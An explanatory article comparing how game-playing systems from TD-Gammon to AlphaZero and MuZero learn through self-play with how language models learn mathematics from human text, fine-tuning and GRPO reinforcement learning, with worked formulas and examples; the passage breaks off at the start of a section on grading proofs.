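# Learning from self-play and learning from human mathematics: how each works and where each has succeeded

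## What counts as learning without human data

Machine learning systems acquire a skill by adjusting themselves to data instead of following instructions fully written by a programmer. The data can come from records of how people play, calculate and argue, or from the system's own attempts at the task. AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go that DeepMind published in October 2017, learned without any human games. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues report that after 36 hours of training the program had overtaken the version of AlphaGo that beat the champion Lee Sedol.

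The famous mathematical results of 2026 came about differently. In September, Quanta Magazine reported, OpenAI settled a prize problem about the equations of fluid flow with 10,000 AI agents running on an unreleased model. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the prime numbers. He had found it with Claude, a large language model, according to *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (Yates, 2026). Training for such a model starts with an enormous body of human writing, and the proof relies on knowledge from that writing. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports the number theorist Filippo Nuccio's view that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years.

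Learning from self-play and learning from human mathematics overlap. AlphaGo Zero had a good deal of human help, and the systems that prove theorems also learn partly by trial and error. A fair comparison has to count what people gave each system, which requires defining some terms.

### The parts of a learning system

A neural network is a mathematical function with a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes in numbers that describe a situation, such as the positions of the stones on a Go board, combines them through several layers, and outputs other numbers. Training changes the weights in small steps that shrink the gap between the output and a target. The methods differ in where the target comes from.

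The first published AlphaGo had two networks. The policy network assigned a probability to each possible next move, and the value network estimated how likely the current position was to end in a win. The program used both to guide a Monte Carlo tree search, which looks ahead mostly along moves that seem promising or that it has explored little.

DeepMind began by training AlphaGo's policy to predict the moves of human experts. This is imitation learning, in which the network improves by matching choices that people made. In reinforcement learning, the system instead acts, receives a reward or a penalty, and adjusts its weights so that choices leading to reward become more likely. Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, calls the main difficulty temporal credit assignment. The reward often arrives only at the end of a long sequence of actions, and the method has to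 determine which of them deserve the credit. A game of Go, for example, can last a couple of hundred moves and yields one bit of information, a win or a loss.

Reinforcement learning in a two-player game also needs an opponent. In self-play, the system plays both sides, so its opponent improves at the same rate as it does. AlphaGo used self-play after the imitation stage. DeepMind refined the policy by reinforcement learning, then trained the value network to predict who would win when the policy played against itself. A system that learns "from scratch" skips the imitation stage and starts with random weights, so its first games are random too.

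A language model is also a policy over text. Given a passage, it assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that might come next. Developers first train it to predict the next fragment across a huge body of mostly human text, a stage called pretraining. This is in effect imitation learning, and the material the model imitates includes textbooks, research papers, worked solutions and many mistakes. The result is called a base model. Developers then usually apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and receives a reward for correct attempts.

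Someone or something has to decide which attempts are correct, and a verifier is any procedure that does this automatically. The rules of Go are a verifier because they determine who has won a finished game. An answer key for a set of exercises is also a verifier, but it can check only the final answer, not the argument that led to it. The usual verifier for whole arguments is a proof assistant, a program that checks each step of a proof written in a formal language.

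Lean is the most important proof assistant in this field. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes it as a programming language that expresses mathematical arguments precisely enough for a computer to verify. Leonardo de Moura started Lean, and for several years only he and Sebastian Ullrich contributed code. It drew wide attention in 2021, when the mathematician Peter Scholze asked its users to check a complicated new proof of his, according to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026). Lean's users have also written Mathlib, a large shared library of definitions and theorems. A new proof can cite anything in Mathlib, much as a paper cites earlier papers, and a learning system can train on Mathlib.

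### Five things people can supply

People may give a learning system the rules of the domain, problems, worked examples, general text, and a scoring method. The rules define which moves or proof steps are legal. The problems are the particular games or statements the system works on. Worked examples are records of people doing the task, such as expert games or finished proofs. General text is any other human writing, whether or not it concerns the task. The scoring method determines what counts as success.

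The phrase "without human knowledge" in the title of the AlphaGo Zero paper refers to worked examples. Silver and colleagues are careful about this and list the knowledge of Go that remained in the program:

- It had the complete rules, which it used to generate positions during the search and to score finished games.
- It scored its training games by the Tromp-Taylor rules, because the Chinese, Japanese and Korean methods give no definite result when play stops before the territorial boundaries are settled.
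- It took in the board as a 19-by-19 image, so that the network's structure matched the grid.
- It exploited the fact that a Go position keeps its meaning when someone rotates or reflects the board.

People had to choose the scoring on this list, even in a game with fixed rules. AlphaZero, which extended the method to chess and the Japanese game shogi, dropped the knowledge about symmetry because the rules of those games are not symmetric. It kept the complete rules, the board-shaped input and a few smaller items, including a cap on the length of chess and shogi games. The cap was based on how long games typically last, and any game that reached it counted as a draw. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) state in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* that the program used no other knowledge of the games.

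DeepMind removed worked examples because expert data is "often expensive, unreliable, or simply unavailable", as the AlphaGo Zero team wrote, and because a system that copies experts may never do much better than they do. Tesauro had made a similar point about backgammon, whose leading players had come to reject many beliefs they once held almost unanimously. The rules of a game carry no such risk because they define the task.

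People supply more of the problems in mathematics than in games. Choosing Go as the problem takes one decision, after which self-play can produce as many positions as needed. A system that proves theorems needs statements worth proving, and these have mostly come from people. For example, people supplied the Riemann hypothesis, its translation into Lean and the definitions it depends on. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes the addition to Mathlib of the theory of the Riemann zeta function and a formal statement of the hypothesis. When the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof on November 21, 2026, they established that the code proves Mathlib's statement. Lean cannot check whether a formal statement means what mathematicians intend. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard had included that question in a short list of tests for any such proof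 eight days before this one appeared.

The table applies the tally to four systems. AlphaProof, DeepMind's theorem prover, contributed to a silver-medal score at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students.

| System | Rules | Problems | Worked examples | General text | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | Go | One game | Thousands of human games | None | Rules of Go |
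| AlphaZero | Chess, shogi, Go | Three games | None | None | Rules of each game, plus a limit on length |
| AlphaProof | The logic of Lean | Human problems, which a language model translated into Lean | Human proofs in Lean | Code and mathematical text | Lean's check of the proof |
| General language model | Only as people describe them in writing | Mostly human exercises and questions | Solutions and proofs within the training text | A large share of available human writing | Predicting the next fragment of text; later answer keys, human ratings and proof checkers |

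Of the four systems, only AlphaZero had no worked examples. AlphaProof received all five inputs, so by this count it is closer to the language model than to AlphaZero, although it took its reinforcement learning method from AlphaZero and its name encourages people to group the two together. AlphaGo and AlphaZero differ in only one column, which makes them useful to compare.

The tally has two weaknesses. First, it records whether an input was present but not how much of it there was. The rules of Go fit on a page, while the training text of a language model would fill a great many libraries. Second, it leaves out the design of the system. AlphaGo Zero's network was modeled on the best image-recognition networks of the time, and its builders tuned its search settings to make it play Go well. The psychologist Gary Marcus warned in 2017 that a program like this may contain its programmers' implicit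 knowledge of how to build machines for problems like Go. AlphaZero partly eases that worry, since it used nearly identical settings for three quite different games. But it still needed a separate network for each game, and *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network trained on shogi cannot play Go well.

### From TD-Gammon to MuZero

Self-play goes back to Arthur Samuel's checkers program of the 1950s, but the first system to reach the level of the world's best players largely through it was TD-Gammon, a backgammon program that Gerald Tesauro wrote at IBM in the early 1990s. Its network took in a position and estimated the probability of each possible result. To choose a move, the early version scored every legal option and took the best. After each move it adjusted its weights *w* by a rule known as temporal-difference learning:

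$$w_{t+1} - w_t = \alpha\,(Y_{t+1} - Y_t)\sum_{k=1}^{t}\lambda^{t-k}\,\nabla_w Y_k$$

Here $Y_t$ is the network's estimate at step *t*, and α is a small number that sets the size of the adjustment. The term $\nabla_w Y_k$ measures how much each weight affected the estimate at step *k*, and λ, between 0 and 1, controls how far back the correction reaches. The rule pulls each estimate toward the one that followed it. At the end of the game, the actual result replaces the next estimate, and this is the only time outside information enters. Over many games, the effect of the results spreads backward to earlier positions.

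Starting from random play, the network learned elementary tactics such as hitting exposed checkers within a few thousand games. There was little reason to expect this, because two random players shuffle their checkers back and forth for hundreds or even thousands of moves, while a human game takes 50 or 60. Tesauro partly credits the dice, which forced the program into a wide variety of positions and helped ensure that even random games ended.

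Tesauro could also compare self-play with imitation, because he had earlier trained a network called Neurogammon on recorded expert games. Neurogammon's input included hand-crafted features, which measure things human experts consider important, such as the strength of a blockade. A version of TD-Gammon that received only the raw position matched Neurogammon after 200,000 games, reaching a strong intermediate level. When Tesauro gave TD-Gammon the same features, it became much stronger than Neurogammon and every other program. Self-play therefore beat imitation when both programs had the features, though the comparison was not otherwise controlled. TD-Gammon is still only a limited example of learning without human knowledge, because the version that came close to the world's best players had human concepts built into its input and decided when to double the stakes using a formula that Tesauro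 added after training.

By 1993 TD-Gammon had played 1.5 million games against itself, and in a 40-game session that year it finished one point behind Bill Robertie, a former world champion. For about 30 years, experts had played an opening roll of 2-1, 4-1 or 5-1 by moving a checker from the 6 point to the 5 point, a bold play called slotting. TD-Gammon rated splitting the two rearmost checkers higher. A few top players tried splitting in tournaments and did well. By 1995 slotting had almost vanished from competition, though it later partly returned for the 2-1.

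DeepMind's series began two decades after TD-Gammon. The first AlphaGo defeated the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015, and a stronger version beat Lee Sedol in March 2016. Silver and Hassabis (2017) write in *AlphaGo Zero* that both versions started from thousands of human amateur and professional games. AlphaGo Master, which beat leading professionals online in January 2017, already used AlphaGo Zero's learning algorithm, but its training began from human games and it kept the hand-crafted features. AlphaGo Zero, published in *Nature* that October, used neither human games nor hand-crafted features. AlphaZero followed in December, adding chess and shogi.

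MuZero, which DeepMind first described in November 2019, learned from experience to predict the consequences of its moves. Its search used those predictions instead of rules that people had programmed into a simulator. People still chose the games it trained on and how they were scored, and it still received the list of legal moves at each actual turn.

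## How AlphaZero learns from its own games

AlphaZero pairs a neural network with a tree search. The network takes in a position *s* and outputs a probability for each possible move, written *p*, and a value estimate *v* between −1 and +1. The value estimate predicts the result for the player whose turn it is: −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw and +1 for a win. The training procedure, as Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) describe it in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, repeats four steps:

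1. From the current position, the program runs a tree search guided by *p* and *v*. The search produces a new set of move probabilities, π, which is usually better than *p*.
2. The program chooses a move according to π, plays it, and searches again on behalf of the other side. It continues in this way until the game ends.
3. The rules give the result *z*, which is −1, 0 or +1. The program stores each position of the game with its π and with *z* from the point of view of the player to move.
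4. Training adjusts the network's weights so that *p* moves toward π and *v* moves toward *z*. The adjusted network then guides the searches in the next games.

The first AlphaGo had separate policy and value networks, plus a fast policy that played some positions out to the end of the game. AlphaGo Zero merged the two networks and dropped the playouts. When Silver and colleagues trained merged and separate networks on the same self-play games, the merged network predicted moves slightly less accurately but judged positions better. Merging the networks raised the program's Elo rating by about 600 points. On this scale of playing strength, a 200-point lead means a 75% chance of winning.

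### How the search spends its effort

No program can examine every continuation in Go. A game lasts around 150 moves with around 250 choices at each, which makes a tree of roughly $10^{360}$ positions (Dean, 2026, *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later*). Monte Carlo tree search builds only a small part of this tree, starting from the current position.

For each move *a* from a position *s* in the tree, the program stores three numbers. *P*(*s*,*a*) is the prior probability, meaning the one the network gave the move before any search. *N*(*s*,*a*) counts how often the search has taken the move. *Q*(*s*,*a*) is the average value of the positions it reached by doing so. Each pass through the tree, called a simulation, starts at the current position and repeatedly takes the move with the highest score:

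$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

The simulation stops when it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree. The network evaluates that position once, producing a prior probability for each move and a value *v*. The program then goes back along the path, adds one to each count, and includes *v* in each average. It reverses the sign of *v* at alternate moves, because a position that is good for one player is bad for the other. In training, AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations per move, which took about 0.4 seconds, and AlphaZero ran 800. The name "Monte Carlo" comes from older versions of the method, which judged a new position by playing random moves to the end of the game.

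The first term of the score favors moves that have turned out well so far. The second is a bonus for moves that have a high prior probability or few visits. A move's bonus shrinks each time the search takes that move and grows slowly as the search takes others, so the search eventually returns to a neglected move. The constant *c* sets the balance between the two terms.

Suppose *c* is 1.5 and the search has made 16 visits from the current position, divided among three moves. The square root of 16 is 4, so each move's bonus is 6 times its prior probability, divided by one more than its number of visits.

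| Move | *P* | *N* | *Q* | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 10 | 0.1 | 6 × 0.6 / 11 = 0.33 | 0.43 |
| B | 0.3 | 5 | 0.2 | 6 × 0.3 / 6 = 0.30 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.1 | 1 | 0.5 | 6 × 0.1 / 2 = 0.30 | 0.80 |

The next simulation takes move C, although the network gave it the lowest probability. Its one visit led to a position worth 0.5, well above the averages for A and B, but one evaluation is weak evidence. If the next visit leads to a position worth −0.3, C's average drops to 0.1 and its score to 0.31, and the following simulation takes B. If the new position is again worth 0.5, C's average stays at 0.5, its score is 0.71, and the search continues to explore it.

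The value of *c* in this example is realistic. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) gives a version in which *c* starts at 1.25 and rises with the number of visits, reaching only about 1.29 by the end of an 800-simulation search.

A search can select a move even when its prior probability is very low. In the second game against Lee Sedol, AlphaGo's move 37 astonished the commentators. Dean writes that the policy trained on human games put the chance of a strong player choosing it at about 1 in 10,000, yet the search selected it. But a low prior can also keep the search from ever trying a good move. After 1,600 visits with *c* at 1.5, an untried move with a prior of 1 in 10,000 has a bonus of only 0.006, so the search will ignore it unless the alternatives look bad. AlphaGo Zero therefore added noise during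 training. At the start of each search, it replaced the prior probabilities with a mixture of 75% network output and 25% random noise, with the noise concentrated on a few moves. The search could then try any move, and later simulations would abandon it if it was bad.

### From visit counts to training targets

Suppose the search continues until it has made 100 visits: 20 to move A, 25 to B and 55 to C. The network's probabilities were 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. The new target π is each move's share of the visits: 0.20, 0.25 and 0.55. The general formula includes a "temperature" τ:

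$$\pi(a) = \frac{N(s,a)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_b N(s,b)^{1/\tau}}$$

At τ = 1 the probabilities equal the visit shares, and as τ approaches zero the probability of the most visited move approaches 1. AlphaGo Zero chose its first 30 moves in each training game at τ = 1, so in this position it would have played A one time in five. Choosing moves this way gave it a variety of openings to learn from. For the rest of the game it played the most visited move.

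Training then reduces a quantity called the loss, which measures how far the network's outputs are from the targets:

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log \mathbf{p} + k\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The middle term is a sum over moves, with each target probability multiplied by the logarithm of the network's probability. In the example it starts at −(0.20 log 0.60 + 0.25 log 0.30 + 0.55 log 0.10), or about 1.67. Its minimum is about 1.00, reached when *p* equals π. The pressure on each move is proportional to the target minus the output, which is −0.40 for A, −0.05 for B and +0.45 for C. A training step therefore makes C more likely, mostly by making A less likely. Because the same weights produce the output for every position, the step also changes the probabilities in similar positions.

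The first term of the loss is the squared error of the value estimate *v*. If *v* was 0.2 and the player to move went on to lose, the error is (−1 − 0.2)², or 1.44. If the player won, it is 0.64. A single result is a noisy label, since a player can lose a good position through a later mistake, but over many similar positions the squared error is smallest when *v* equals the average result. The last term penalizes large weights, which helps keep the network from memorizing individual games. In it, θ stands for the network's weights and *k* is a small constant, 0.0001 in AlphaGo Zero.

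A simpler design would train the network only on the move that the search selected, with a target of 0, 0 and 1 for the three moves. Anthony, Tian and Barber developed a method very similar to AlphaGo Zero's at about the same time. In *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017), they compared the two kinds of target in Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite edges. Both networks mispredicted the search's chosen move about 47% of the time, but the one trained on visit shares was about 50 Elo points stronger. Because visit shares record how close the decision was, training on them penalizes the network lightly for confusing two moves of similar strength and heavily for missing one that is clearly best.

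Visit shares are a poorer target when the search is short. *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization* (2020) shows that they approximate the probabilities that maximize expected value minus a penalty for departing from the network's prior. *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* (2026) points out that the exact solution is essentially the probabilities that would make every move's score equal. After 16 visits in the example, the scores are still far apart. Making them equal would give move C a probability of about 0.37, but it has received only 1 of the 16 visits. With more simulations, the visit shares and the exact solution converge.

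### Why the search can teach the network

The network can learn from targets it helped to produce because the search adds information by applying the exact rules of the game. The search follows a line of play for several moves and evaluates the position it reaches, where a threat may already have succeeded or failed. If the line reaches the end of the game, the search uses the true score given by the rules instead of the network's estimate. The result *z* also comes from outside the network.

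This explains how learning can start from random weights. At first the network's values are meaningless, and searches early in the game accomplish little. Near the end of a game, though, some simulations reach finished positions, so the visit counts begin to favor moves that win. Once the network can judge late positions, searches that reach those positions produce better targets for somewhat earlier ones. TD-Gammon's training similarly spread information backward through the game, but it chose moves without a deep search.

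AlphaGo Zero's ratings show how much search contributes. The fully trained network had an Elo rating of 3,055 when it played its most probable move without search, and 5,185 when it used five seconds of search per move.

Anthony and colleagues measured a single turn of the cycle in Hex. They trained a network to imitate a plain tree search, which ran 10,000 simulations per move without a network. The network alone played about as well as the search, winning 87 of 162 games, even though it did not look ahead. When they used the network to supply prior probabilities to the search, the combination won 97% of its games against the plain search. The network made the search about half as fast, but this slowdown mattered little because doubling the number of simulations in the plain search gave it a win rate of only 56% against the original.

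Anthony and colleagues call the search the "expert" and the network the "apprentice". The search finds strong moves for one position at a time and discards most of its work once the game moves on. The network learns patterns common to many searches and immediately applies them to positions that no search has examined, which gives the next search a better starting point. Researchers call this alternation policy iteration. *Policy Gradient Search* (2019) notes that in the simplest form each improvement looks one move ahead, while AlphaZero's search improves the policy over many moves at once.

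The search also reduces the effect of the network's errors. A traditional chess program assumes best play by both sides and passes a single evaluation back to the current position, so the largest error in the tree can decide the move. AlphaZero averages the network's evaluations of all the positions it has reached below a move, and Silver and colleagues argue that the errors tend to cancel. A good policy also lets the search examine fewer positions. AlphaZero examined about 60,000 chess positions per second, while the leading program Stockfish examined 60 million.

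Self-play can work without search. The first AlphaGo improved its policy with a basic method called REINFORCE, which made all of a player's moves in a game more likely after a win and less likely after a loss. A blunder in a won game was therefore reinforced as much as the move that won it. AlphaZero reduces this credit assignment problem by giving each position its own target, the visit counts from its search. A game of 200 moves yields 200 sets of visit counts but only one result. In Hex, Anthony and colleagues found that their method outperformed REINFORCE. In a related test on the video game *Ms. Pac-Man*, Schrittwieser and colleagues replaced MuZero's search-based training with Q-learning, a standard method that learns the value of each action without looking ahead. The system learned more slowly and ended with a much lower score.

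These targets take a lot of computation to produce because each move in a training game requires hundreds of evaluations by the network. DeepMind used 5,000 specialized processors to generate AlphaZero's games and only 16 newer ones to train the network on them. The chess version played 44 million training games.

### An opponent of the same strength

Self-play keeps the two sides evenly matched as they improve, which matters because a network learns little from one-sided games. If each side wins half the time, the result of a game carries one bit of information. Against an opponent who wins 99% of the time, it carries about 0.08 bits on average. A network that output −0.98 for every position in such games would have an average squared error of only 0.04, without learning to tell good positions from bad ones. When the players are equal, the network can reduce its error only by learning which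 positions lead to wins.

AlphaGo Zero's training games became more complex as its play improved. After 3 hours of training, both sides concentrated on capturing stones, as human beginners do. After 19 hours, their moves took account of territory, influence and which groups of stones could survive. A game at 70 hours contained several simultaneous battles and ended in a win by half a point. Nobody set the order in which AlphaGo Zero learned these skills, and it differed from the order in which people learn them. Human beginners learn early about the "ladder", a capturing sequence that can run across the whole board, but AlphaGo Zero learned it only much later in training.

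DeepMind tried several ways to choose the opponent. The first AlphaGo's policy played against randomly selected earlier versions of itself. AlphaGo Zero generated its games with the best network so far, and a new network had to win more than 55% of 400 test games to replace it. That threshold is about two standard errors above an even score, so a network that was no better would rarely pass by luck. AlphaZero dropped the test and always used the latest weights.

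Even against an equal opponent, the program learns mainly about positions that its own play produces, and two copies of a network can misjudge the same positions. The noise in the search and the random choice of opening moves widen the range of positions but do not guarantee that training covers every weakness. Whether self-play must converge on sound play is a theoretical question.

### What the game supplies

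The training procedure depends on four things that a board game provides:

- **Exact rules.** For any position and move, the program can compute the next position without error. It can also go back and try a different move, which it does hundreds of times before committing to one.
- **A finite list of legal moves.** The network needs a fixed set of outputs. In Go there are 362, one for each point on the board and one for passing. The chess version has 4,672 and the shogi version 11,259. The program sets the probability of every illegal move to zero and rescales the rest.
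- **A certain end.** The value estimate learns from *z*, which exists only when a game finishes. AlphaGo Zero's games stopped when both players passed or after 722 moves.
- **An automatic score.** The program can determine the result of millions of games without asking a person.

Silver and colleagues write in the AlphaGo Zero paper that the method applies most directly to zero-sum games of perfect information. In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss, so a single number can score a position for both sides. Perfect information means both players see the whole position, so the search can start from the true state of the game.

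Mathematics provides only some of this. A proof checker such as Lean has exact rules and an automatic score. But a step in a proof can introduce any formula, so there is no finite list of moves, and a failed attempt can go on forever. There is also no opponent whose strength keeps the problems at a suitable level. A theorem prover that uses AlphaZero's method needs some other way to limit the choices and find problems of the right difficulty.

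### What MuZero removed and what it kept

AlphaZero's search used the rules for three purposes: to compute the position after each move, to exclude illegal moves, and to recognize and score finished games. MuZero replaced all three with predictions by a neural network. Schrittwieser and colleagues divide the network into three functions:

$$s^0 = h(o_1,\dots,o_t), \qquad r^k, s^k = g(s^{k-1}, a^k), \qquad p^k, v^k = f(s^k)$$

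The function *h* converts the observations so far, such as recent board positions, into a list of numbers called the hidden state. Given a hidden state and a possible move, *g* produces the next hidden state and predicts any immediate reward. The function *f* produces move probabilities and a value, as AlphaZero's network does. The search looks several moves ahead by applying *g* repeatedly, without using the real game.

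MuZero trains all three functions together. It takes a position from a stored game, applies *g* to the next five moves played in that game, and compares the predictions at each step with the stored rewards, results and search probabilities. The hidden state only has to support accurate predictions of the quantities that the search uses, so it need not resemble a board or contain enough information to reconstruct one.

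The search therefore excludes illegal moves only at the current position, where the real game supplies the list of legal ones. Deeper in the tree, it relies on the network, which quickly learns to give almost no probability to moves that never occur in its training games. The search also does not detect the end of a game, so it can continue past a checkmate. Training teaches the network to keep predicting the same result from that point on.

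MuZero matched AlphaZero's strength in chess, shogi and Go. In Go, its learned model remained useful in searches of 10 seconds per move, about 100 times as long as those in training. In 57 Atari video games, longer searches helped only slightly and stopped helping at about 100 simulations, perhaps because the model's predictions were less accurate than in Go.

The method also worked on Atari games, which have only one player, so it does not need an opponent. Because these games can last up to 108,000 frames, MuZero set its value targets without waiting for the final result. It added the points from a limited number of steps to the search's estimate of the points that would follow.

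MuZero kept AlphaZero's cycle of search and training, along with the 800 simulations per move in board games. It also still depended on the real game during training. A program applied the true rules to every move MuZero actually played and returned the new position and the score. MuZero's designers also used their knowledge of the rules in at least one place. They gave its network the last 100 positions of a chess game, up from 8 in AlphaZero, because the draw rules depend on what happened many moves earlier.

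## How language models learn mathematics from human writing

AlphaZero's search produces its training targets, but a language model in pretraining takes them from existing text, so it can start from the mathematics that people have written down. Leading laboratories such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic do not release the training data or full recipes for their best models. *Nothing from Something* (2026) notes that the exact details of o1, OpenAI's first "reasoning" model, are not public. Google DeepMind's *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) credits "a suite of novel technical improvements" for a recent version of the Gemini Deep Think model, without listing them. Many developers who let anyone download a finished model still withhold its training data, and *MiroMind-M1* (2025) says that even projects with open recipes leave out details needed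 to reproduce them.

Olmo 3 is an exception, because the Allen Institute for AI released the data, the code and intermediate versions of the model from every stage. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes them at length.

### Predicting the next token

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For a text of *T* tokens, pretraining adjusts the weights θ to reduce the loss

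$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

where $p_\theta$ is the probability that the model gave to the actual token $x_t$ after processing the tokens before it. This is the same kind of term that trains AlphaZero's move probabilities, except that the target puts all its weight on the one token the writer used. Suppose a textbook states that the sum of two odd numbers is "even". If the model gave that word a probability of 0.9, the word adds about 0.1 to the sum. If the probability was 0.01, it adds 4.6.

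To make the loss small, the model has to learn whatever makes mathematical text predictable. That includes vocabulary, notation and known theorems, because the hypotheses of a famous theorem make its conclusion a likely continuation. It also includes habits of proof. For example, a proof that begins by assuming the opposite of its claim will probably reach a contradiction.

Very little of the text needs to be mathematical. Of the 5.9 trillion tokens in Olmo 3's pretraining data, 76.1% came from general web pages, 13.6% from scientific PDFs and 6.9% from computer code. Web pages chosen for their mathematics made up 2.6%, and papers from the preprint server arXiv 0.9%. Together, these two sources still came to about 200 billion tokens.

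The loss weights every token equally, which suits mathematics badly because one false step can ruin a 1,000-token proof while leaving nearly all of its text unchanged. Errors also accumulate. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time, and the errors are independent, it will complete a 100-step argument correctly only 37% of the time.

Two early systems relied mainly on this kind of training. OpenAI's GPT-f (2020) learned from web text and then from proofs in the formal language Metamath, and Metamath's users accepted some of its short proofs into their library. Google built Minerva (2022) by further training a general language model on scientific papers and mathematical web pages. Minerva wrote its solutions in ordinary language and had no way to check them. It did best when it produced many solutions and took the most common answer.

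### Imitating worked solutions

Fine-tuning on worked solutions uses the same loss on a much smaller and more selective body of text. Each example is a problem followed by a solution, often with a long record of the reasoning, including false starts and checks. Developers now introduce some of this material earlier, during midtraining, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning. The table shows how the larger Olmo 3 model, with 32 billion weights, scored as its training progressed. The first score is an average over several mathematics tests for base models. The second is for the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest in which every answer is a whole number.

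| Stage | Training material | Base-model math average | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 5.5 trillion tokens, mostly web text | 48.4 | |
| Midtraining | Two runs of 100 billion tokens, rich in math, code and reasoning | 69.7 | |
| Long documents | 100 billion tokens | 61.4 | |
| Fine-tuning | 2.3 million worked examples in all subjects | | 66.2 |
| Preference tuning | 200,000 pairs of better and worse responses | | 70.7 |
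| Reinforcement learning | About 105,000 problems and requests | | 72.5 |
| Longer reinforcement learning | The same, for about three times as many steps | | 78.1 |

Midtraining used far fewer tokens than pretraining but raised the average mathematics score by 21 points. The model lost some of this gain when it trained on long documents.

Olmo 3's performance got worse when Ettinger and colleagues fine-tuned it further on solutions from Qwen 3 32B, a strong model of the same size. The same solutions did help when the team paired each one with a response from a far weaker model and trained Olmo 3 to prefer the better of the two. DeepMind's worry about the limits of copying experts seems to apply here too, although the expert was another language model.

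Most of these worked solutions are machine-written. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes six open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, most of them pretrained on 22 trillion tokens, of which about 10 trillion were synthetic. The synthetic text included solutions to about 250 million mathematics problems. Computer programs had generated over 80% of the problems from templates or similar procedures, and two other language models wrote the solutions. The K2 team did not check the answers. They reasoned that a text containing "2+2=5" has one wrong token among many correct ones, so discarding every flawed solution would waste good training material.

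The largest K2-Horizon model scored 92.5% on the 2026 AIME after midtraining, before its own reinforcement learning began. Imitation can therefore teach reliable multi-step reasoning if the examples contain it. But the models that wrote those examples had first learned from human text and then gone through reinforcement learning. Machine-written solutions reduce the need for people to supply worked examples directly, but the resulting model still depends on human mathematics.

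### Rewarding correct answers

Reinforcement learning needs only problems with known final answers, not worked solutions. Olmo 3's checker uses algebra software to compare the model's answer with the known answer, and returns 1 if they match and 0 otherwise.

Training then has to convert these rewards into changes to the weights. Much recent work uses Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, a method that DeepSeek researchers introduced in 2024. The model makes a group of attempts at the same problem, and attempt *i*, with reward $r_i$, receives the advantage

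$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

where the mean and the standard deviation are those of the group. Suppose 2 of 8 attempts are right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each right attempt gets 0.75 / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25 / 0.433, or about −0.58. Training makes the tokens of the right attempts more likely and those of the wrong attempts less likely, in proportion to these numbers. It also limits how far any one update can change a token's probability.

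GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same advantage, so a successful attempt reinforces its detours and mistakes along with the steps that mattered. Olmo 3's attempts averaged more than 10,000 tokens. REINFORCE had the same weakness in the first AlphaGo. GRPO has no search to correct it, so it needs many attempts to distinguish the useful steps from the rest.

Olmo 3's version of the method does not divide by the standard deviation, because dividing gives extra weight to problems that the model nearly always solves or nearly always fails. With the division, a single success in 8 attempts gets +2.65, while each success gets +1 when half the attempts are right. Without the division, these values are +0.875 and +0.5.

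If all 8 attempts are wrong, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. The same happens if all 8 are right. A model that solves a problem once in 10 attempts has a 57% chance of at least one success in a group of 8. If it solves the problem once in 1,000 attempts, the chance is 0.8% and almost all the computation spent on the problem is wasted, so the base model must already be able to solve the problem some of the time.

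On easy problems, reinforcement learning can improve a model early in its pretraining. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports experiments that applied reinforcement learning to a model at different points in pretraining and tested it on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Reinforcement learning raised the model's scores after as few as 4 billion tokens of pretraining. By 10 billion, reinforcement learning alone did as well as fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning, though the fine-tuning used only one solution per problem.

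The content of the earlier training also affects what a model learns from reinforcement learning. Ettinger and colleagues applied the same reinforcement learning to two early base models, and the one whose midtraining contained too little reasoning did not learn to write longer solutions, backtrack or check its answers. Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning can add abilities that the base model lacks entirely.

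Language models learning mathematics lack the evenly matched opponent that self-play provides, so their developers have to find problems of the right difficulty. Developers ran the smaller Olmo 3 model on each problem eight times and removed the problems it solved more than five times. During training, the program also discarded groups of attempts that all received the same reward, and drew new problems until the batch was full. NVIDIA used a similar filter for a model that writes proofs, keeping 9,597 problems that the model had solved in one, two or three of four attempts (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026, *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*).

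### Grading proofs without an answer key

Checking answers against a key can't reveal faulty reasoning, and it doesn't work for problems that ask for a proof. Formal provers avoid both difficulties by writing in Lean, but most human mathematics is in ordinary language. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) instead trained a language model to grade proofs.

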